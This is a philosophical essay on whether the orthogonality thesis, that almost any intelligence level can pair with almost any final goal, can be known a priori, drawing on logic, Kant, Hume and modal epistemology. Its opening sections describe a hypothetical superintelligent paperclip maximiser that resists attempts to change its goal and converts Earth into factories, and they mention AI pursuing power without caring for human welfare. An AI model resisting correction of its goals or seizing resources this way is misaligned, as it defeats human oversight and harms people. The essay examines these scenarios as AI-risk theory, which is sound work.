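# Can the Orthogonality of Intelligence and Goals Be Established A Priori?

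## The orthogonality thesis and what it would mean to know it a priori

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined agent of great intelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, so this agent does not want paperclips in order to sell them or please its makers. It is the standard illustration of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal. Whether such an agent could exist depends a good deal on what "could" means, and people who agree that it could exist often mean different things by the word.

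In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that it "seems perfectly possible" for a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, to have a single arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, and to resist any attempt to change it. He imagined that a well-meaning team of programmers might create one by making a big mistake in designing its goal system, and that the machine would turn first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. The goal is deliberately dull, since nobody is likely to build a machine for that purpose, as LessWrong's *paperclip maximizer* points out, and paperclips carry none of the emotional weight of curing cancer or winning wars.

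People care about the thesis mainly because it contradicts the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see for itself that paperclips are pointless, or that cruelty is wrong, and would become good unaided. *Orthogonality*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book on AI risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, presents the thesis as a reply to this intuition. The hope is one version of convergence, the rival claim that sufficiently intelligent agents end up with the same goal or one of a few goals. If the hope were sound, developers would not need to give a machine good values. Arbital's reference article *Orthogonality Thesis* holds that the hope is false and draws two practical lessons, that people can build a nice AI and that they can also fail, in which case the AI will not decide to be nice anyway.

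### Bostrom's formulation

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the orthogonality thesis its name and usual wording. It describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so that an agent at more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. On this view, an agent as highly intelligent as the paperclip maximiser could instead want human beings to flourish, want to calculate the digits of pi for ever, or want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

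Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A person can show as much of it in planning a burglary as in planning a hospital. He avoids using the word "rationality" alone because some philosophers take it to include having sensible aims, and he wants the concept most relevant to predicting what a system would do. The thesis fits David Hume's view that belief alone cannot move anyone to act, though Bostrom argues that it does not depend on that view.

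Each point on the graph, Bostrom wrote, represents a "logically possible artificial agent", apart from some weak constraints. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for very complex motivations. To count as having a goal at all, an agent may need to have that goal built into the way it makes decisions, and this too takes processing power. And a mind that can modify itself and urgently desires to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. These exceptions trim the edges of the graph and leave the middle alone, which is presumably why he was content to cover them with the phrase "more or less". (Stuart Armstrong later defended a narrower thesis about highly intelligent agents only.)

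Bostrom limits the claim further in the paper's fourth footnote. He notes that the logical possibility of combining some level of intelligence with some goal does not imply that it would be practically easy to give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings, even for someone who already knew how to build the intelligence. Readers can easily miss the footnote because he makes claims about ease elsewhere in the paper. He thought an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values, and he called a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi "probably technically easier" to build than a benevolent one. He may be right, but these are claims about engineering, and the graph doesn't support them.

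### A priori knowledge and the grades of possibility

A claim is a priori if someone can know it, or have good reason to believe it, by reasoning alone, without observing particular things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* uses vixens as an example. Anyone who understands the word "vixen" can work out that all vixens are female, but finding out whether all vixens are cunning requires observing them. A claim can be a priori even if learning the words in it takes experience. A priori reasons can still mislead. Kant was perhaps justified a priori in believing that every event has a cause, but many physicists now think that some subatomic events have none. So even a successful a priori argument for the orthogonality thesis would leave the thesis open to revision.

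A description is consistent if it contains and implies no contradiction, so "a bachelor with a dog" is consistent and "a married bachelor" is not. Something is conceivable if someone can think or imagine it without noticing a contradiction, which means that even something contradictory can be conceivable. For example, most people can picture a village barber, himself one of the villagers, who shaves exactly those villagers who do not shave themselves. But this description is contradictory, because if the barber shaves himself, then he does not, and if he does not, then he does. Bostrom introduced his examples by remarking that one can "easily conceive" of an AI that wants only to count sand. One can, but it takes a further argument to show that the description of such an AI contains no unnoticed contradiction.

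Possibility itself comes in grades, and a trip from London to New York illustrates the three that matter most for the thesis.

- Logical possibility is what the laws of logic and the meanings of the words do not rule out. Making the trip faster than light is logically possible. The description involves no contradiction, even though physics forbids the journey.
- Physical possibility is what could exist under the actual laws of nature and with finite resources. Making the trip in fifty minutes is physically possible, but nobody has built a passenger plane that fast.
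- Practical possibility is what people, or machines they build, could bring about. Making the trip in eight hours is practically possible, and people do it every day.

Both limits on the journey, the speed of light and the speed of existing planes, are examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012). *The Epistemology of Modality* (Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner, 2007, revised 2021) explains that whatever is practically possible is physically possible, and whatever is physically possible is logically possible. Neither inference holds in reverse. Many philosophers also recognise metaphysical possibility, which they place between logical and physical possibility, though they dispute its borders.

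How much reasoning alone can establish depends on the grade of possibility. It is best suited to questions of logic and the meanings of words. People learned the laws of nature by observation, so a claim that a paperclip maximiser is physically possible seems to need at least one premise from physics, and a claim that it is practically possible also needs some knowledge of engineering. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pressed a version of this point in the comments on Arbital's article, asking whether "arbitrarily powerful" agents include a very dumb search procedure with unlimited computing power. If they do, the thesis is much easier to defend, but it then concerns agents that no physical system, with its limited resources, could run.

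### One name for several claims

Even after settling on a grade of possibility, people use "orthogonality thesis" for claims with different logical structures. Three of these claims need separate names.

- Weak form: for more or less any feasible goal, there is at least one possible agent such that it is highly intelligent and has that goal.
- Strong form: for more or less any feasible goal, there is such an agent at no extra cost. It need be no harder to build, and no less efficient, than the difficulty of achieving the goal itself requires.
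- Statistical reading: among the agents that arise, you learn almost nothing about an agent's goals by learning how intelligent it is.

The weak form is a modest existence claim. Arbital's article applies it to the whole space of possible designs. If one kind of AI cannot take on a particular goal, that is not a counterexample, because another design might be able to. The word "feasible" excludes goals that nobody could achieve under any incentive, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

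Arbital's article illustrates the strong form with a thought experiment in which aliens promise a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People could readily work out how to make a great many. They would estimate how many paperclips each plan would yield and look for plans with high yields, while still attending to needs such as eating. According to the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at this as an equally able agent that does it for the money. The claim would be false if, for instance, the paperclip maximiser could keep its goal only through a blind spot that stopped it noticing how pointless paperclips are and also made it a worse planner. The weak form could still be true if the agent were highly intelligent despite this handicap.

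It is unclear how large a loss of efficiency would refute the strong form. In the same comments, Yudkowsky proposed that the thesis is true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equivalent resources, and about as advanced technologically. Christiano had assumed a stricter test, in which the efficiency gap shrinks towards zero as systems become more sophisticated. Yudkowsky stood by 99% confidence in the thesis. Christiano thought that figure much too high even if the paperclip maximiser had to be only half as efficient as its rivals, though he would have called that version very likely. It is hard to see how the absence of a contradiction could decide between the 95% and 50% thresholds, and Arbital's article presents orthogonality as meant to be true in practice, not by definition.

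The statistical reading, by contrast, is a claim about a population of agents. On this reading, learning that an agent's intelligence is at level I barely changes the probability that it has goal G, or P(G | I) ≈ P(G). *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a 2022 essay, attributes this reading partly to the name, since many people who know some statistics take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Its author ran two small polls of people in the effective altruism community, where the thesis is well known. In one, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and the author reports that some respondents may have read "no relationship" as "no strict logical implication". Still, the results are about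 what one would expect if people were using one name for two claims.

A small table shows how far apart those claims are. Suppose that a world contains a thousand artificial agents, distributed like this:

| | Wants paperclips | Wants people to do well |
|---|---|---|
| High intelligence | 10 | 490 |
| Low intelligence | 490 | 10 |

Every cell contains at least one agent, so every combination is possible, and the weak form holds for these two goals. Yet almost all the agents are in two cells, so intelligence strongly predicts goals. An agent picked at random has a 50% chance of wanting people to do well, but a highly intelligent agent has a 98% chance. The statistical reading is therefore false of this world. Swapping the two columns of numbers still leaves an agent in every cell, but now 98% of the highly intelligent agents want paperclips. The weak form is compatible with both worlds and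 doesn't indicate which is more like ours. The strong form wouldn't settle this either, because even if both sorts of agent were equally easy to build, the numbers would depend on which sort people tried to build and what their methods produced.

The labels "weak" and "strong" are not standard. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), the weak thesis is that a given intelligence and goal are compatible in some environment, and the strong thesis is that they are compatible in any environment. The paper's counterexamples count against that strong thesis but have no direct bearing on the strong form as defined here.

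Recent critics mostly dispute claims about which agents arise. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible but disputes whether such goals would last among agents that have to survive, improve themselves and compete. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses paperclip scenarios as highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values, whereas what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. This fails as an objection to the weak form, because the way evolution built minds does not rule out other kinds of mind. But it deserves consideration as evidence about which agents to expect, and a defender cannot answer that evidence by pointing out that the paperclip maximiser involves no contradiction.

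*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the orthogonality thesis in terms of what training does not guarantee: a system may be very good at reasoning from means to ends and still not care about human welfare or the moral good. The weak form of the thesis, which says only that such a system is possible, is enough to refute the view that intelligence guarantees goodness. It is compatible with the view that intelligence only makes goodness likely, since that view allows exceptions.

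## What follows from the fact that a claim contains no contradiction

A description of the paperclip maximiser contains no obvious contradiction, but neither does a description of a unicorn or of a ten-kilometre-high mountain in Belgium. Philosophers and logicians have argued for more than two centuries about what we can conclude from such facts. They were mostly discussing geometry, arithmetic and God, but their findings apply to claims on any subject.

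We can often show that a claim's consistency is no reason to believe it by checking that its denial is consistent too. For example, there is no contradiction in saying that it rained in Göttingen on 1 June 1899, or in saying that it stayed dry that day. If consistency were a reason to believe it rained, it would be an equally good reason to believe it didn't, so it favours neither claim. Anyone who wants to know whether it rained has to look for a weather record.

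If a claim's denial is inconsistent, however, the claim must be true. "Some vixens are male" contradicts the meaning of "vixen", so it must be true that no vixens are male. The proof is the contradiction in the denial, not the consistency of "no vixens are male", since many false statements about the weather are also consistent.

Claims about logical possibility are a special case because consistency is enough to establish them. If the claim that it rained is consistent, then logic and the meanings of words did not rule out rain, and we can know this without a weather record. Much bad reasoning moves from a proof that something was possible to the belief that it happened, usually through enough steps to make the error hard to notice.

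### Hilbert, Frege and the omnipotent being

In 1899 the mathematician David Hilbert published a set of axioms for Euclidean geometry and set out to show that they do not contradict one another. His method, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* describes in detail, was to give the geometric words new meanings. A "point" becomes a pair of numbers (x, y), a "line" becomes a triple of numbers (u, v, w) in which u and v are not both zero, and the point "lies on" the line when ux + vy + w = 0. The axioms then become truths about numbers. Any derivation of a contradiction from the axioms would still work under the new meanings, so it would produce a contradiction in the theory of real numbers. The geometry is therefore consistent if the theory of real numbers is.

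The logician Gottlob Frege wrote to Hilbert that December that axioms need no such proof. He took axioms to be truths about space, and truths cannot contradict one another. Hilbert answered that he had always said the exact reverse. If arbitrarily chosen axioms do not contradict one another, then they are true and the things they define exist. He wrote that this was for him "the criterion of truth and existence".

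Frege replied in January 1900 with an example. Suppose we knew that the statements "A is intelligent", "A is present everywhere" and "A can do anything" were consistent, together with everything that follows from them. Frege said it was not evident to him that we could then infer that such a being exists. The inference also fails the test of the consistent denial, because the statement that there is no such being seems just as free of contradiction.

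Hilbert could fairly answer that he had been talking about mathematics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supposes that he would have agreed with Frege about everything outside it. In Hilbert's view, axioms describe a pattern of relations. He told Frege that his "points" could be any system of things, even love, law and chimney sweeps, as long as they stood in the right relations to one another. If being a point is just having a place in such a pattern, it is less strange that consistency should be enough for existence. Philosophers of mathematics still disagree about whether it is enough. Those who side with Frege think that any proof that mathematical objects exist must come from more fundamental principles.

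In 1929 Kurt Gödel proved the completeness theorem, which gives Hilbert's slogan a precise meaning. It says that every consistent set of first-order axioms has a model. First-order axioms generalise about objects but not about properties of objects. A model is a collection of objects, plus an interpretation of the words, that makes every axiom true. Dean (2020), in *On consistency and existence in mathematics*, applies this to Frege's example. The three statements have a model in which "A" names the Empire State Building and we stipulate that the words "intelligent", "omnipresent" and "omnipotent" apply to it. Frege would presumably protest that these words already have meanings, and he could add axioms to specify them. But if the longer list is consistent, the theorem supplies a model for that too, and in Gödel's construction the thing that counts as omnipotent will be a number, such as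 17. The theorem guarantees only an object that fits the pattern of the sentences, which need not be intelligent, omnipresent or omnipotent in the sense Frege meant.

Giving words new meanings can also hide a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "Jones had a nightmare" and "Jones didn't have a dream". Suppose "Jones" stands for the number 7, "had a nightmare" for being prime, and "had a dream" for being greater than 12. Both sentences are then true, so they are consistent by Hilbert's standard. On their ordinary meanings they conflict, because a nightmare is a kind of dream. On one interpretation, this was Frege's complaint about Hilbert's method, though Frege never used such an example and scholars disagree about what he had in mind. Consistency of form is weaker than consistency once the meanings of the words are spelled out. Only the latter guarantees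 logical possibility, which depends on meanings as well as on the laws of logic.

Consistency can also be hard to establish. Frege thought that the only way to show that several requirements are compatible is to point to something that meets them all. Hilbert hoped for a more direct method, and later logicians found one that works for his geometry. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every set of first-order axioms, whether it is consistent. Even a single case can be hard. Dean explains that the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is true if and only if one particular first-order formula is consistent, so deciding whether that formula is consistent would settle the conjecture.

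Both men soon had reason for caution. According to IMA's *The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme* (2026), mathematicians knew by 1904 that concepts they had regarded as unproblematic made set theory contradictory. When Frege tried to derive arithmetic from logic, he believed that his axioms were true and therefore needed no consistency proof. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction that followed from them.

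### A consistent theory that asserts a falsehood

A theory can be proved consistent and still be false, and arithmetic provides an unusually clear example. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard set of first-order axioms for adding and multiplying the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Nearly all mathematicians believe that it is consistent. If they are right, a four-step argument shows that PA plus the statement "PA is inconsistent" is also consistent.

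1. Gödel found a way to give every formula and every proof a code number. The statement "PA is consistent" then becomes a statement about numbers: no number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of PA. Logicians abbreviate this as Con(PA).
2. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* states it, applies to any consistent system with enough arithmetic in it. Nobody can prove the consistency of such a system within the system itself. So if PA is consistent, nobody can derive Con(PA) from its axioms.
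3. Suppose that adding the denial of Con(PA) to the axioms led to a contradiction. That would amount to a proof by contradiction of Con(PA) from PA, and step 2 rules out any such proof.
4. So the axioms of PA together with the denial of Con(PA) are consistent. But the denial is false, because it asserts that some number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1, and there is no such proof.

From the enlarged theory one can derive that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1. Yet, as Yan Sheng points out on a mathematics blog, one can also derive, for each particular number, that it does not code such a proof: 0 does not, 1 does not, and so on. No contradiction can be derived from this, because a proof has finitely many steps and so can use only finitely many of the statements about particular numbers, which is not enough to show that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1.

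By the completeness theorem, the enlarged theory has a model, because it is consistent and first-order. The ordinary whole numbers, which PA was meant to describe, cannot be that model, because the added statement is false of them. The model begins with 0, 1, 2 and the rest, but after all of these come extra elements, each larger than every ordinary number. One of the extra elements meets the condition that, among ordinary numbers, would mark the code of a proof of 0 = 1. Pruss (2025), in *Some stuff about models of PA+~Con(PA)*, remarks that this sounds very weird until one sees what such a "proof" amounts to in the model. The extra element does not encode any finite list of formulas, so nobody could read a proof off it. Dean compares this element to a point at infinity in geometry.

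If the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA) are true of the ordinary numbers, one can add either Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent, or its denial without contradiction. Only the theory with Con(PA) would be true. Mathematicians who accept Con(PA) do so for reasons other than its consistency with the axioms. For example, they may think the axioms are true, or they may rely on Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof, which uses methods that go beyond PA.

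Some philosophers have concluded that Hilbert's criterion needs to be stricter. Stewart Shapiro, who thinks that mathematics is about structures, proposes a stronger condition for existence than consistency, and he denies that PA plus the negation of Con(PA) meets it. Dean notes that Shapiro leaves the condition undefined and has to assume as an axiom that whatever meets it exists. Consistency is exactly defined, and a theorem guarantees that consistent theories describe structures, but these include structures that Shapiro wants to exclude.

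### Kant on concepts and things

Immanuel Kant had already warned against a related mistake in *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He says that a concept must be free of contradiction for a matching thing to be possible, but that this is far from sufficient. His example is a figure enclosed by two straight lines (A220/B268). Nothing in the concept of two straight lines, or of their meeting, rules out such a figure. Kant held that the impossibility comes from space itself, where no one can construct the figure because two straight lines that cross once never meet again.

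He therefore separated logical possibility, which belongs to a concept that does not contradict itself, from real possibility, which belongs to a thing. For him, a thing is really possible if it agrees with the formal conditions of experience, which are space, time and a few basic concepts such as cause. He also discussed invented powers, such as a mind that perceives the future directly instead of inferring it, or that shares the thoughts of people far away. He argued that the possibility of such powers has no foundation without support from experience and its known laws, though he did not claim to find a contradiction in these ideas.

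Kant returns to the distinction at A596/B624, where he discusses the ontological argument, which tries to derive the existence of a supremely real being from its concept alone. In a note before his objection that existence is not a real predicate, he says that a concept can be free of contradiction and still be empty, and that nobody should infer the possibility of a thing directly from the possibility of its concept. An argument from a consistent concept of God to God's existence must therefore show first that such a being is really possible, and then that it is actual.

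Kant's example of a figure enclosed by two straight lines is out of date, but it still supports his general point. On a globe, the straightest possible lines are great circles, and any two of them enclose a figure. Mathematicians have since worked out consistent geometries in which this is normal, so Kant was right that the description contains no contradiction. But he also thought people could know a priori that space excludes such a figure, and since Einstein, physicists have treated the geometry of space as something to measure. Whether a concept is consistent is still a different question from whether anything in the world can match it, and the second question may depend on observation more than Kant allowed.

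### Coherent stories that are false

Someone might agree that consistency alone proves little and ask instead for a large body of claims that also support and explain one another. Some philosophers even define truth as this kind of coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* defines a coherence theory as one on which a proposition is true if and only if it coheres with some specified set of propositions. Coherence here usually means something stronger than consistency and weaker than logical entailment.

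Russell objected that a false story can be perfectly coherent. William Stubbs, a historian and Bishop of Oxford, died a natural death in 1901, but a writer could compose a detailed history in which he was hanged for murder, with a victim, a motive, a trial and a remorseful letter to his archdeacon that all support one another. In *What Is Truth?* (1912), Russell argued more generally that nobody has grounds for assuming that just one set of beliefs can be coherent, and that a novelist with enough imagination could invent an entire past for the world. He returned to Stubbs in *My Philosophical Development* (1959), half a century after first using the example. Russell found it impossible to believe that the hanging was part of the whole of truth, and he argued that a whole of truth has to be built from propositions that are already true in the ordinary sense.

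A coherence theorist can reply that the definition refers to a specified set, such as what people actually believe or what they would believe at the end of inquiry. Nobody believes that Stubbs died on the gallows, so the story does not cohere with that set. This may save the theory, but it relies on a fact about which beliefs people hold, and that fact cannot be derived from the story's own coherence. It is also unclear whom Russell was refuting. Candlish and Damnjanovic, in *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, say they believe that none of the philosophers usually called coherence theorists held the theory now known by that name, though they set out to argue only for a more modest conclusion. Even if they are right, a story about the bishop can still be coherent and false.

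Laurence BonJour made a more careful attempt to answer this kind of objection in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), with a theory he later abandoned. The theory concerned when a belief is justified, and he still took truth to be agreement with reality. He required a coherent system to include observation. It must treat as reliable many beliefs that a person comes to hold without inference or choice, such as the belief that there is a red book on the desk. A novelist's invented past has no such input. BonJour argued that if a system keeps taking in beliefs of this kind and stays coherent over the long run, the most likely explanation is that it roughly matches the world. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of the novelist, but it relies on observation and on an inference to the best explanation, so it doesn't show that coherence alone is enough.

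### When a consistent story is enough

In some arguments, though, a consistent story is enough. The best-known example comes from the philosophy of religion. In 1955 John Mackie argued that belief in God is worse than unsupported, because its main doctrines contradict one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Problem of Evil* presents his charge as the claim that four statements cannot all be true: God is all-powerful, God is all-knowing, God is perfectly good, and evil exists.

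This is a very strong claim, and Alvin Plantinga saw that its strength made it vulnerable. In *The Free Will Defence* (1965), he set out to show that God's perfection does not entail the absence of moral evil, meaning the evil that results from people's choices. His general method for showing that a statement p does not entail a statement q was to find a third statement r that is consistent with p and, together with p, entails that q is false. For instance, "Ann is a vegetarian" does not entail "Ann has never eaten meat", because it is consistent with "Ann ate meat until last year". This last statement doesn't have to be true, as long as it could be true of someone who is now a vegetarian.

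In Plantinga's argument, p is the statement that God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good, and q is the statement that God creates nobody who does wrong. His r is the statement that God creates some free persons and that every possible free person would do wrong at least once. If p and r are both true, God creates people who do wrong, so q is false. So if p is consistent with r, God's perfection does not rule out moral evil.

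Mackie had anticipated part of this. He asked why God could not have made people who freely choose the good every time, given that a person can freely choose it on one occasion. Plantinga agreed that a world of such people is logically possible, but he denied that God could simply bring it about, because causing people to choose well would make those choices unfree. Whether free people would always choose well is up to them, and it is at least possible that none would. Mackie could not assume otherwise, because he was trying to prove an entailment. Every extra premise he used had to be a necessary truth, and the premise that some possible person would never go wrong is not one.

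Earthquakes and diseases are harder to blame on human choices, so Plantinga extended the defence to them by supposing that Satan and other free spirits cause them. Antony Flew had already called this sort of move a desperate expedient and asked for independent evidence of the devils. That demand would be fair in most arguments, but it doesn't apply here because Plantinga was rebutting a charge of contradiction. For that purpose, he wrote, the hypothesis need not be "probable or even true", only consistent with the existence of God.

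Many philosophers accept that the defence works. Adams (1985), in *Plantinga on the Problem of Evil*, judges that Plantinga argued convincingly for consistency, and adds that he never claimed to know God's actual reason for permitting evil. Giving that reason would be a theodicy, and Plantinga offered only a defence. Bradley (2007), in *The Free Will Defense Refuted and God's Existence Disproved*, disagrees and alleges several non sequiturs in the proof, some of them about whether the added story really meets the condition of consistency. Consistency is the right target, because the defence would fail if p and r, which Plantinga called evidently consistent, led to a contradiction, but it does not need them to be plausible. Someone can also accept the whole defence and still think that the amount of suffering in the world makes God's existence unlikely, which is the subject of much of the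 later debate.

A proof of consistency refutes a charge of logical impossibility and establishes logical possibility, but it establishes nothing more. The refutation is almost immediate, since to call a description logically impossible is to say that it implies a contradiction, and the proof shows that it does not. The test of the consistent denial shows why the proof goes no further. Suppose someone wants to conclude that the thing exists, that it is common, or that people could build it. If the denial of that conclusion is also consistent, the proof gives no reason to prefer the conclusion. If the denial is inconsistent, the conclusion is true, but someone has to find the contradiction in the denial to show it. The rule holds even for Hilbert's slogan. In the one area where consistency does lead to existence, the inference requires Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees only that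 a model exists.

A proof that the idea of a brilliant mind devoted to paperclips is consistent, with "intelligence" meaning skill at choosing means to ends, would refute a critic who thinks such a mind is a contradiction in terms, like a married bachelor. It would also establish the weak form of the orthogonality thesis for that one goal, as a claim about logical possibility, though covering more or less every goal would take a more general argument. Being able to conceive of such a mind does not prove that it is consistent. Even a real proof would not settle the other versions of the thesis. One can suppose without contradiction that a paperclip maximiser costs no more to build than any equally able agent or that it costs ten times as much, and that most highly intelligent agents care nothing for human beings or that most of them are kind. To choose between these possibilities, a defender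 of the thesis needs premises about how minds work and how people make them.

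## Whether a mind that can be conceived is thereby possible

Bostrom warns against expecting machines to want what people want. He asks readers to picture a space of all possible minds, with every human mind in one small cluster. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had little in common, but they are close neighbours in this space because their brains were nearly identical in design. An intelligent alien would probably share a few human concerns, such as food, injury or offspring, because it too would have evolved, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them. Bostrom then says that one can easily conceive of an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

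The remark works well as a warning. Someone who assumed that every mind must fear death may notice that they have just imagined one that doesn't. On the next page, however, Bostrom calls the agents on his graph logically possible, and it is easy to get from the one remark to the other by a short argument:

1. People can conceive of a highly intelligent agent that wants only to count sand.
2. Whatever people can conceive is possible.
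3. So such an agent is possible.

Bostrom doesn't set out this short argument himself, and he gives a better reason for orthogonality: an intelligent search for plans can serve any goal. Unlike the short argument, this claim about how planning works doesn't depend on what anyone can imagine. The short argument depends almost entirely on its second step.

### Hume's maxim and its counterexamples

David Hume stated the second step in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), calling it an established maxim in metaphysics that "nothing we imagine is absolutely impossible" (1.2.2). His examples were a golden mountain, which we can imagine and so conclude could exist, and a mountain without a valley, which we cannot imagine and so regard as impossible. He then applied the maxim to geometry. Because he thought he had an idea of an extended thing made of indivisible parts, he concluded that such a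 thing was possible and dismissed the mathematicians' proofs to the contrary as quibbles. But the axioms of Euclidean geometry do imply that every line can be divided again, regardless of what anyone can picture.

Hume did say that the mind must conceive the thing "clearly". He could therefore answer easy counterexamples, such as the self-contradictory village barber, by saying that nobody clearly conceives of such a barber. But then people need a way to tell when they are conceiving clearly, and the theologian Antoine Arnauld had already shown how hard that is.

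Arnauld was replying to René Descartes, who argued in his *Meditations* (1641) that he could clearly understand himself as a thinking thing without a body, and that his mind could therefore exist without one. Arnauld gave the example of a student who knows that a certain triangle is right-angled but has not yet learned Pythagoras's theorem. The student may doubt or even deny that the square on the longest side equals the sum of the squares on the other two. By Descartes's reasoning, the student could conclude that God can make a right-angled triangle without this property. But the property follows from the right angle. The student's idea of the triangle was accurate but incomplete, and the student did not notice that anything was missing.

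Descartes answered, in part, that overlooking a property is different from clearly understanding a thing that lacks it. This seems right, but it doesn't help the student, who cannot tell by introspection which of the two he is doing. Someone who imagines a brilliant mind that cares only about sand could be in the same position. Perhaps a concern for other things follows from great intelligence by some long chain of reasoning that nobody has worked out. Arnauld's example gives no reason to think so, but it does show that the ease of imagining such a mind is no evidence against that connection.

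Saul Kripke raised a different difficulty in his 1970 lectures, later published as *Naming and Necessity*. Before chemists discovered that water is H2O, people could easily conceive of its being something else, and in a sense they still can. Kripke argued that water nonetheless could not have been anything else. If lakes had contained some other clear, drinkable liquid, that liquid would have resembled water without being water. So people can conceive of something that is impossible, and armchair reasoning alone cannot show them that it is.

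The philosopher David Chalmers, who defends a careful version of Hume's maxim, replies that people who conceive of water without H2O are imagining a possible situation. Another liquid could have filled the lakes, and their only mistake is to call it water. The mistake is easy to make because "water" applies to whatever has the same underlying nature as the stuff in actual lakes, and people had to discover that nature by experiment.

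This sort of mistake is unlikely to affect the sand-counter as long as "intelligence" names a skill, as it does for Bostrom, because anything with the skill then counts as intelligent, whatever is inside it. A critic could instead use the word for the underlying nature of whatever goes on in clever human beings, as "water" is a word for H2O. An artificial planner might then turn out not to be intelligent, but it would plan just as well. Kripke's example also concerns metaphysical possibility, the disputed grade between logical and physical possibility. "Water is not H2O" is consistent with the laws of logic and the ordinary meaning of "water", so, unlike Arnauld's example, it doesn't threaten a claim that is only about logical possibility.

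### What conceiving has to include

Stephen Yablo, in *Is Conceivability a Guide to Possibility?* (1993), tried to rescue the maxim by setting a stricter standard for conceiving. On his account, one has to imagine a situation and take it to be one in which the thing is true. Supposing that it is true, or finding no objection to it, is not enough. For example, nobody knows any reason why the Goldbach conjecture could not fail for some very large even number, but nobody can imagine a situation that contains such a number. A person who tries will probably picture a computer printing out a very long number and mathematicians looking astonished. In that situation people believe that the conjecture is false, but they could believe it because of a bug. Yablo would say that the person has neither conceived of the conjecture's being false nor found it inconceivable, which leaves the matter undecided.

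Peter van Inwagen thought that this standard was about right and that it left people knowing much less about what is possible than philosophers suppose. His best-known example, from *Modal Epistemology* (1998), is transparent iron. Picturing a scientist who accepts a Nobel Prize for discovering it and holds up a glassy lump is not enough, because nothing in that scene makes the lump iron. Whether iron can let light through depends on how its atoms and electrons behave, so imagining transparent iron properly would take the kind of detail that physicists use to explain superconductivity. Hardly anyone who claims to conceive of transparent iron has worked this out. Van Inwagen concluded that we don't know whether it is possible, not that it is impossible. He thought that we do know many everyday possibilities, such as that a table could have stood on the other side of the room.

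Chalmers separates several things that people mean by "conceivable", and two of his distinctions are enough to place these examples.

One distinction is between negative and positive conceivability. A description is negatively conceivable if reasoning does not rule it out, and positively conceivable if someone can imagine a situation that makes it true, much as Yablo requires for conceivability. For people now, the falsity of the Goldbach conjecture is negatively but not positively conceivable.

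The other distinction is between what seems conceivable at first glance and what would still seem conceivable on ideal reflection, meaning reasoning that no better reasoning could overturn. Chalmers illustrates the gap with a puzzle about infinitely many grim reapers. You are alive at noon, and only a reaper can kill you. The first will kill you at 1 pm if you are still alive then, the second at 12:30, the third at 12:15, and so on, each one halving the time since noon. Each reaper is easy to imagine, and it seems that they could all exist together. But you cannot be alive at any moment after noon, because some reaper would already have acted, and no reaper can have killed you, because the next one on the list would have done so earlier. The description is therefore contradictory, although each part is consistent on its own.

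The sand-counter's parts are also easy to imagine separately, since great skill at planning and the aim of counting something are both familiar. The thesis concerns whether they can go together. As with the reapers, imagining each part separately does not settle that question.

Chalmers argues that conceivability on ideal reflection, at least of the positive kind, is a reliable guide to possibility, and that there are no clear counterexamples. Other philosophers dispute this, but the dispute matters less here, because a description in which ideal reasoning would find no contradiction is consistent, and logical possibility requires only consistency. But nobody reasons ideally, so the difficulty lies in showing that a particular description would survive every objection, including those nobody has thought of, rather than in defending Hume's maxim.

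### How far anyone has conceived of the sand-counter

The sand-counter easily meets the lowest of these standards, since it shows no contradiction at first glance. It still seems free of contradiction after years of argument, during which many critics of the orthogonality thesis have granted that such agents are possible.

Whether someone has positively imagined a highly intelligent agent whose only final goal is counting depends on what they pictured. They probably pictured a machine on a beach with a number going up on its display. This is no better than picturing the Nobel ceremony, since a simple sorting machine could look exactly the same. To imagine a highly intelligent agent, one has to add what its intelligence would do. The agent notices that the waves keep changing the total, so it studies currents and models them. It designs cheaper sensors, earns money to pay for them, and persuades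 the island's residents to keep off the beach. To make counting its only final goal, one also has to imagine it giving up the money, the sensors and the oceanography whenever the count would go better without them.

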